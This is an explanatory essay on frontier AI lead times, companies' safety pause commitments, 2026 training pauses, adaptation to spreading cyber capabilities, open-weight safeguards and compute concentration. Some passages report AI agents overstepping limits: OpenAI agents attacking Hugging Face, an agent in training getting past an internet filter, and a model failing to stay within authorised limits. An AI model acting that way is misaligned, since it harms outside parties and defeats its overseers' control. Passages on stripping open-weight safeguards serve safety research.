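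Holden Karnofsky's imaginary company Magma needed a lead. Karnofsky wanted Magma to weigh the danger of acting too soon and deploying an unsafe system against the danger of waiting so long that someone less cautious deployed one first. He hoped Magma could use its early systems to help with alignment research and strengthen its security.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to speed up AI research enormously, and thought the United States would manage that period far better with a two-year lead over China than with a two-month one. He thought it could give up part of a long lead to do more alignment work, but expected it to race ahead regardless if the lead was short.

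*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In that essay, the lead mattered mainly for the balance of power between states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also described chip controls as a way to give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

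Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted plans by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He thought plan D, in which the leading company isn't willing to spend much of its lead on safety, was the most likely.

| Plan | Who is ahead of whom | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The careful project, with OpenAI's help | Not stated |
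| Karnofsky's Magma | One company ahead of all others | 6 months to 2 years |
| Aschenbrenner | The United States ahead of China | Nearer 2 years than 2 months |
| Amodei's entente | Democracies ahead of authoritarian states | Not stated |
| Greenblatt's plan A | Nobody, because a strong international agreement mostly ends the race | Around 10 years |
| Greenblatt's plan B | American companies, with strong government support | 1 to 3 years |
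| Greenblatt's plan C | One company ahead of less careful ones | 2 to 9 months |
| Greenblatt's plan D | One company that won't spend much of its lead | Very little, with 10 to 30 concerned employees doing what they can |

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1. Since GPT-4, any company that had paused for six months after taking the lead would have lost it.

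The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch counted every change of leading model, even when both models came from the same company. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. The seven-week figure therefore understates how long a company's lead lasts.

A better measure for safety plans is how long another company takes to outscore a given model. The table gives rough examples, calculated from Epoch's published scores and release dates.

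| Leading model | First higher-scoring model from another company | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), February 2026 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), May 2026 | 84 days |

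These leads range from about three weeks to three and a half months. Two fall within the two to nine months of Greenblatt's plan C, one falls just short, and none comes close to Karnofsky's six months. They are also less precise than they look, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 47 days earlier, scored 161.3. Epoch still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first, but the two companies were effectively level.

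Open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months on the same index, so a company that pauses will usually lose its lead to a closed rival first. Greenblatt measures the lead in plan C only against companies that would spend less on safety, so the plan wouldn't end if an equally careful company overtook the leader. But the leader would have to know that the company was equally careful.

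Unreleased models can make a company's real lead longer or shorter than the index suggests. Epoch's table, for example, has no score for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A company may have a much better model than the one it sells, or a competitor may be hiding one, as DeepMind did with Gopher for about a year. Because a company can only guess what its rivals have built, it may pause when it has no lead or keep racing when it has a long one.

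### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's safety policy shows how this uncertainty affects a company's commitments. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July version (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

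Anthropic's new commitments depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or could plausibly explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
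| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments don't cover the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has neither a significant lead nor careful competitors, and it hasn't promised to delay. It doesn't define "significant lead" in months, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but it didn't commit to doing so.

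Karnofsky, who had imagined Magma in 2022, led the work on Anthropic's new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and that the old policy had specifically mentioned doing so if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another reason for the change was that admitting a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause under the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it.

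According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time by saying it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether earlier descriptions of such commitments had ever meant pausing even if nobody else did. One thought it would be strange to read "we will delay" as having an unstated exception for cases where competitors did not delay.

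Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would give first place to a less careful company, and weaker if the other companies are about equally careful or would feel pressure to pause too. But the critics have a good point. People make commitments in advance because they expect to be tempted to break them later, and a company would be most tempted to keep going in a close race.

### The training pauses of 2026

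The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some work in 2026, though no published promise about leads required it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the part of its reinforcement learning aimed at models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

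OpenAI stopped some work again in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

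The summer pause had no obvious effect on OpenAI's position. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, at 53 points each. By late November, OpenAI's best public model was behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The autumn pause and the cancelled release probably contributed, but the two companies had often traded the lead before, so outsiders can't say how much of the gap came from the pause.

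Anthropic then paused while it was in the lead. On 30 November, Amodei announced that, in addition to the six-week delay in pre-training its next model, the company would stop releasing new advanced models to the general public for the time being. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic planned to use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and build computer systems that better protect its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

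Six weeks is 42 days, which is shorter than three of the four leads in the table above. If those leads are typical, Anthropic could delay its model this long without falling behind, but it would have little room for a second delay. The effect on its lead will be clear only when the model comes out. Amodei admitted that launch setbacks had been costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors don't seem to have punished the company for a six-week delay, although it had been listed for less than two weeks and its share price was already volatile.

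In the same essay, Amodei argued that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In response, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't and that sometimes it has no real choice. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals' safety practices from second place. If so, losing the lead hurts Anthropic's strategy less than the reasoning behind its 2026 policy suggests.

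Anthropic has not decided how it will handle longer delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy on the speed of research, as well as its rules about releasing dangerous models.

### Ways to get more time

Supporters of lead-based plans can accept that today's leads are short and still argue that companies or governments could lengthen them.

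One way to get a longer lead is for the leading American companies to agree to slow down together. Their lead would then be over the nearest developer outside the agreement, probably a Chinese one about six months behind. This could extend a lead of a few weeks or months to about half a year, which is enough for Greenblatt's plan C and reaches the lower end of Karnofsky's range. But if one company left the agreement, the others would be back to the shorter lead.

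Good security can also preserve a lead that theft would otherwise destroy. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories protected their secrets so badly that China could copy the key methods and weights, and he wanted government help to stop this. But improving security takes time. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to protect its weights better, giving up some of its lead now to make the rest safer.

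Governments can also slow rivals down, as the United States tries to do with export controls, or more forcefully, through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a country that seemed close to dominating the world through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging its projects. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

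Their argument counts against plans that depend on a lead as much as it defends them. They opposed a secret national project to build superintelligence first because they thought China would notice it and might attack. If they are right, a lead of a few months gives too little time for safety work, while a very long lead may be too dangerous to keep. Deterrence could still give everyone more time if each side held back to avoid an attack, but neither side would have to use that time for safety work.

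Deterrence has practical problems too. A government has to know how far its rival has got, which is hard when the rival's models are unreleased. Threats between the United States and China also do nothing about the race between American companies, where the leads are shortest. The American government could instead pass a law that applies to all of those companies. Threatening a government's data centres does not deter a small group that already has a copy of the model, so Hendrycks and his co-authors combined deterrence with controls on chips and better protection of model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

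## Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, answered them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that advanced models could help people hack power grids or make biological weapons, and that somebody would try. But she thinks that only increasingly intrusive surveillance could stop such models from spreading, and that even this would probably fail. She would rather prepare for them before they spread.

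### The adaptation buffer

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track frontier developers by their computing power, but stopping novices from engineering smallpox requires keeping a specific capability from them even as it gets cheaper every year.

She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise argues that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

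Toner calls the time available for defence an adaptation buffer. It starts as soon as people can clearly forecast a capability, which is before the preparation window opens, and ends when that window closes. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner and by delaying the spread of new ones, for example by keeping the best models private for a while. Toner would use this time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, use the best models to build defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. She offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity.

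Her strategy relies much less on the few-projects assumption than nonproliferation does. It doesn't depend on the control claim, and it needs the leading projects to stay ahead only until the defensive work is done.

### Where society can intervene

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already worked out a way to look for defensive measures. They follow a harm through five steps and ask what someone could change just before each one. The table uses their example of a criminal who writes phishing emails to trick employees into giving away access to a company's files.

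| Step | In the example | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Training the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Offering it only through an API, or releasing it in stages |
| Use | The criminal writes to the employees | Avoidance: hiding staff contact details, punishing offenders |
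| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's secret files | Defence: training staff, limiting who can open the files |
| Impact | A foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: planting misleading documents among the real ones |

The measures in the first two rows change the model or who can use it, so they need the developer's cooperation. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three kinds adaptation. These work equally well whether a criminal uses a closed model, a leaked one or one from a country with no AI rules. Some have nothing to do with AI, such as backup power that helps a hospital cope with an attack on the electricity grid.

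Adaptation also avoids a drawback of restricting models. Removing all knowledge of virology from a model so that it can't help a terrorist make a virus also prevents it from helping a medical student.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. A resilient society is one that can do this well. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread.

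### Cyber defence in 2026

The main trial of this strategy so far began in April 2026. Anthropic feared that people would misuse the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

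Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

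Mozilla concluded that defenders could now win "decisively". An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of skilled work looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If a model can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert could, the attacker gains nothing from those months of work. But Mozilla also needed skilled staff. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to better techniques for steering the models and filtering out useless results. Organisations without such staff will probably get less from early access.

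Defenders outside these schemes got no such help, which is why Hugging Face had to rely on the open-weight GLM-5.2 in July.

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Estimates differ on how close the two models are. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. It also reports an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, which would make it roughly equal to the best models of April. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, which suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite reached that level.

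The gap to GPT-6 Astra was clearly larger. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So by the end of August, the time to prepare for Mythos-level skills had run out or nearly run out, but there was still time to prepare for Astra-level skills.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's October study, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build attacks that worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks also used a flaw that nobody had publicly reported, which either Mozilla's search in the spring had missed or a later change had introduced. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Epoch AI warned the company. A similar attempt on Google's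 Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, so a well-defended program can still resist attack, though a better model might succeed.

Epoch AI's finding shows the risk of repairing software in public, because attackers can use each fix to find the flaw. Anthropic had seen the same problem with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The best answer is to deliver updates faster, as Epoch AI recommends. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that Mozilla is also changing the timing of its fixes to avoid revealing weaknesses in two layers of the browser's defences at once. It already keeps some of its tests secret until users have the update.

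Criminals seem to be using these skills less effectively than the tests suggest they could. In June a researcher told Axios that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was not very good, and that few attackers knew how to use the models at scale (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But in August researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The blog post *a year to fix security* argues that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 is now cheap enough for almost anyone to run day and night with hardly any human involvement. Ten of the 13 attacks in Irregular's results were unfinished, which suggests that this is still an exaggeration for difficult targets.

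### Where preparation is too slow

Defences against a new disease take much longer to build than a browser fix, which a browser maker can write in days and send to every user. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Some of these measures would take years, and the buffer before the capability spreads may already be almost over. When she wrote, Toner thought that models able to help novices make known pathogens were close enough for the buffer to have begun. By mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, according to SaferAI tests cited by The Next Web.

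Those tests don't show that an amateur could make a weapon, which also requires laboratory skill. But if the danger is real, nobody can watch for it in copies that run on private hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

Institutions can also be slower than the models. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang that changes its tactics in a week. Official testing lags too. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu had published the weights. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants such assessments within 72 hours of a release (CNAS, 2026). That would help defenders choose what to fix first, but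 anyone could already have downloaded the model by then.

The window to prepare can also close suddenly. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Zhipu came close to doing this with GLM-5.3, which it built in two months on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Anyone with the public GLM-5.2 weights and enough chips could, in principle, have done similar training without announcing it.

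Toner does not claim that adaptation will be enough, especially if several new dangers arrive within a few years. She is also much less hopeful about using it against AI systems that escape human control. Societies have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than people.

### Safeguards for open weights

Developers could make the window longer, or its end less dangerous, by changing what they publish. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pre-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted more than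 ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after pre-training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

This is a big improvement on refusal training, which is easy to remove. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also very small by current standards. The method is less promising for limiting hacking ability, because a model learns to attack software from much of the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. Zhipu did the opposite and deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

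Another approach tries to make safeguards resist tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) showed that small changes to an attack could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

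Some companies publish separate models that screen requests and answers, such as Mistral's Shieldstral. These can protect a business that wants its own service to behave well, but a criminal will not install one.

The remaining option is to delay releasing the weights. On 14 August, Zhipu announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access first and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

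Two weeks is enough for a browser maker that issues updates almost weekly, but does little for a hospital or a power company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Zhipu's extra work on safeguards also seems to have achieved little, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks and Anthropic got around its protections with fairly simple techniques.

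### American policy on Chinese open models

The American government has no way to withdraw models like GLM-5.3, so it has concentrated on who uses them. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may care more than most about price, but the data also leave out companies that run the models on their own machines.

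Reuters reports that the Trump administration is considering a rule that would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hope the rule would discourage companies from using the models without banning them. Reuters' sources did not know whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers. A federal website has also used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

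On 20 November two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their report has 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees ask the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An order made public in October had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

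A general ban on Chinese AI models would be harder. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites Kyle Chan's view that a ban could conflict with constitutional free speech protections because the models are freely available online. Other analysts warn that it could hurt start-ups that depend on the models. Rules for government suppliers avoid most of these problems.

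Uren found the committees' account of the security risks vague, since any AI system may have faults that tests miss. He thought their best idea was to support American alternatives. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and companies can adapt an open model in ways they can't adapt a closed one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes the committees' proposed "national American open-weight initiative", which would provide public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and legal access to leading American models for training.

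Such models would reduce American companies' dependence on China, but procurement bans and domestic alternatives do not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. The initiative could also leave less time to prepare. Legal access to frontier models for training is authorised distillation, and if it works, American open models will follow the frontier more closely than Chinese ones do now. Their weights could not be recalled either. The shared testing facilities could reduce that risk if developers had to use them before publishing the weights.

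## Whether the few-projects picture was refuted or weakened

Some conclude from this history that the few-projects assumption was wrong and that people should plan for a world of many comparable AIs. Others think a weaker version holds, in which few companies can lead but many can follow. More recently, some have argued that the assumption is becoming true again, because the leading companies outspend everyone else, keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build the next ones. The three groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly about which of the four claims matters.

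### A world of many AIs

Within three months of the LLaMA leak, Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo thought the few-projects picture no longer held. In their essay on Schneier on Security, they wrote that control would now take "an entirely different approach than regulating the large players". They thought the large companies might withdraw their models from the open community, but that it was too late for this to help.

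They disputed the control claim but not the entry claim. They conceded that open source "isn't very good at original innovations" but argued that the community becomes overwhelming once somebody has shown it something to copy, which is a fair description of a fast follower. Fraud and disinformation need only an adequate model, so the failure of the control claim is enough to make regulating Google and OpenAI ineffective against them.

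The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They would rather make society resilient than keep models in a few hands, a restriction they think would be very hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

A more ambitious prediction is that many AI systems that match or exceed human ability will coexist in a rough balance, without the single winner that Yudkowsky described in 2008. Whether this happens depends heavily on how long one round of self-improvement takes. If training a successor takes three to six months and the closest rival is three months behind, the leader gets at most one round ahead. A system that could improve itself every six hours would complete about 360 rounds in the same three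 months.

Many comparable AIs would also change the safety problem. If one AI is going to take control of everything, its developers have to make it safe at the first attempt, whereas with a series of systems they can learn from early failures. Well-behaved AIs can also help contain a dangerous one, provided defence isn't much harder than attack. But competition might favour the AIs that spend the least effort on human interests, so people who expect a balance don't necessarily find it reassuring. They mainly dispute the lead claim, and the short leads on Epoch's index support them so far.

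### Few leaders, many followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown described the weaker version in 2023, before there was much evidence for it. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly concluded that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier but can follow it.

Ho thinks the list of leaders could change. Chinese companies could smuggle or rent more chips, and China becomes more likely to make good ones itself as time passes. But he thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and he quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may be widening. He adds that some followers may not be trying to build the most capable model, because they can win customers with a cheaper one that is nearly as good.

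Publishing weights is a separate decision that each follower makes and sometimes reverses. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has moved the other way. These decisions matter for the control claim because the strongest open models come from perhaps ten companies, though thousands of people can alter them. Anyone who wants to influence releases could still list those companies. The list is longer than it was in 2022, and most of the companies on it are Chinese, so American regulators can't command them.

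People who hold the two views often have different harms in mind, so they can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the assumption failed. Someone worried about ransomware cares about when an ordinary criminal gets a capability, so the persistence and control claims matter most, and both look weak. If the worry is instead the first AI that could escape human control, the entry claim matters most, followed by the lead claim, because the concern is who builds that AI and how much time they have. Open-weight models six months behind may then seem a secondary problem.

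### Who can pay

The clearest evidence that the assumption is becoming true again is financial. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the four largest American spenders' own forecasts of their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The table shows their forecasts for 2026 in billions of dollars.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
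|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

The October forecasts add up to $720–740 billion. In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. A follower whose budget doesn't grow at a similar rate takes longer to match each new generation.

These sums show who owns computing capacity, which is not quite the same as who trains the best models. Microsoft and Amazon rent much of theirs to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers also rented chips in foreign data centres until the United States limited this in November. Money alone has not guaranteed good results. Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers despite Meta's resources.

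The spending may not last. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also had negative cash flow, and that the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their results. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. If investors lose patience, the leaders' advantage in compute could stop growing. But a shortage of money would probably hurt smaller developers first, so it could also leave fewer companies at the frontier.

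The companies at the front have hardly changed since 2023. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, o1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have each led Epoch's index, and all came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is good evidence for the entry claim but has little bearing on the others, since the same three companies have kept overtaking each other.

### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies may be moving from restricted releases, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, to no outside release at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees think the companies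 should stop training new ones.

Her sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

Withholding models from release would remove one of the main ways followers catch up, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. It would also make the published figures for how far followers lag less informative, because those figures cover only released models.

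The control claim would become more plausible for the newest capabilities, because a rule for two or three companies would reach every copy of the models concerned. But the rule would have to cover the companies' own use of them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Thieves could still steal the weights. The arrangement would also last only as long as companies accept the lost income, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits.

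### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The companies also use their internal models to do research. Ho called this a wildcard in April, because it could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their shares of compute stayed the same. He thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both improve at the same speed. The leader then doubles its speed and the follower doesn't. If one unit of ability is a month's progress at the old speed, the gap after t months is

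6 + t

The lag in months behaves differently. For the first six months, each new model from the follower matches one that the leader released before it sped up, so the lag stays at exactly six months. After that it is

t ÷ 2 + 3

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 | 30 | 15 |

Half a year after the change, the gap in ability has doubled and a chart of lags would show nothing unusual.

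Alternatively, the follower may keep copying everything the leader does, six months later. The lag then stays at six months, while the gap settles at 12 units, twice what it was. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the gap would grow from about 0.28 to about 0.55, and 0.55 is what the frontier used to gain in a year. Defenders would have the same number of months to prepare for twice as much new ability. A careful leader would have a bigger advantage but no more months to spend on safety.

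### Are the leaders speeding up?

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, as measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

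METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace without that assistance would be about

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times the old one

Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

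The estimated acceleration depends on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and fall to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. The last column applies the calculation above to a follower that starts six months behind and doesn't speed up.

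| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Gap in ability after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest | 1.1 | 7 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 | 11 |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 14 |
| METR, including Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 | 17 |
| METR, highest | 2.9 | 29 |

At the lowest estimate the gap would hardly change in a year, and at the highest it would almost quintuple.

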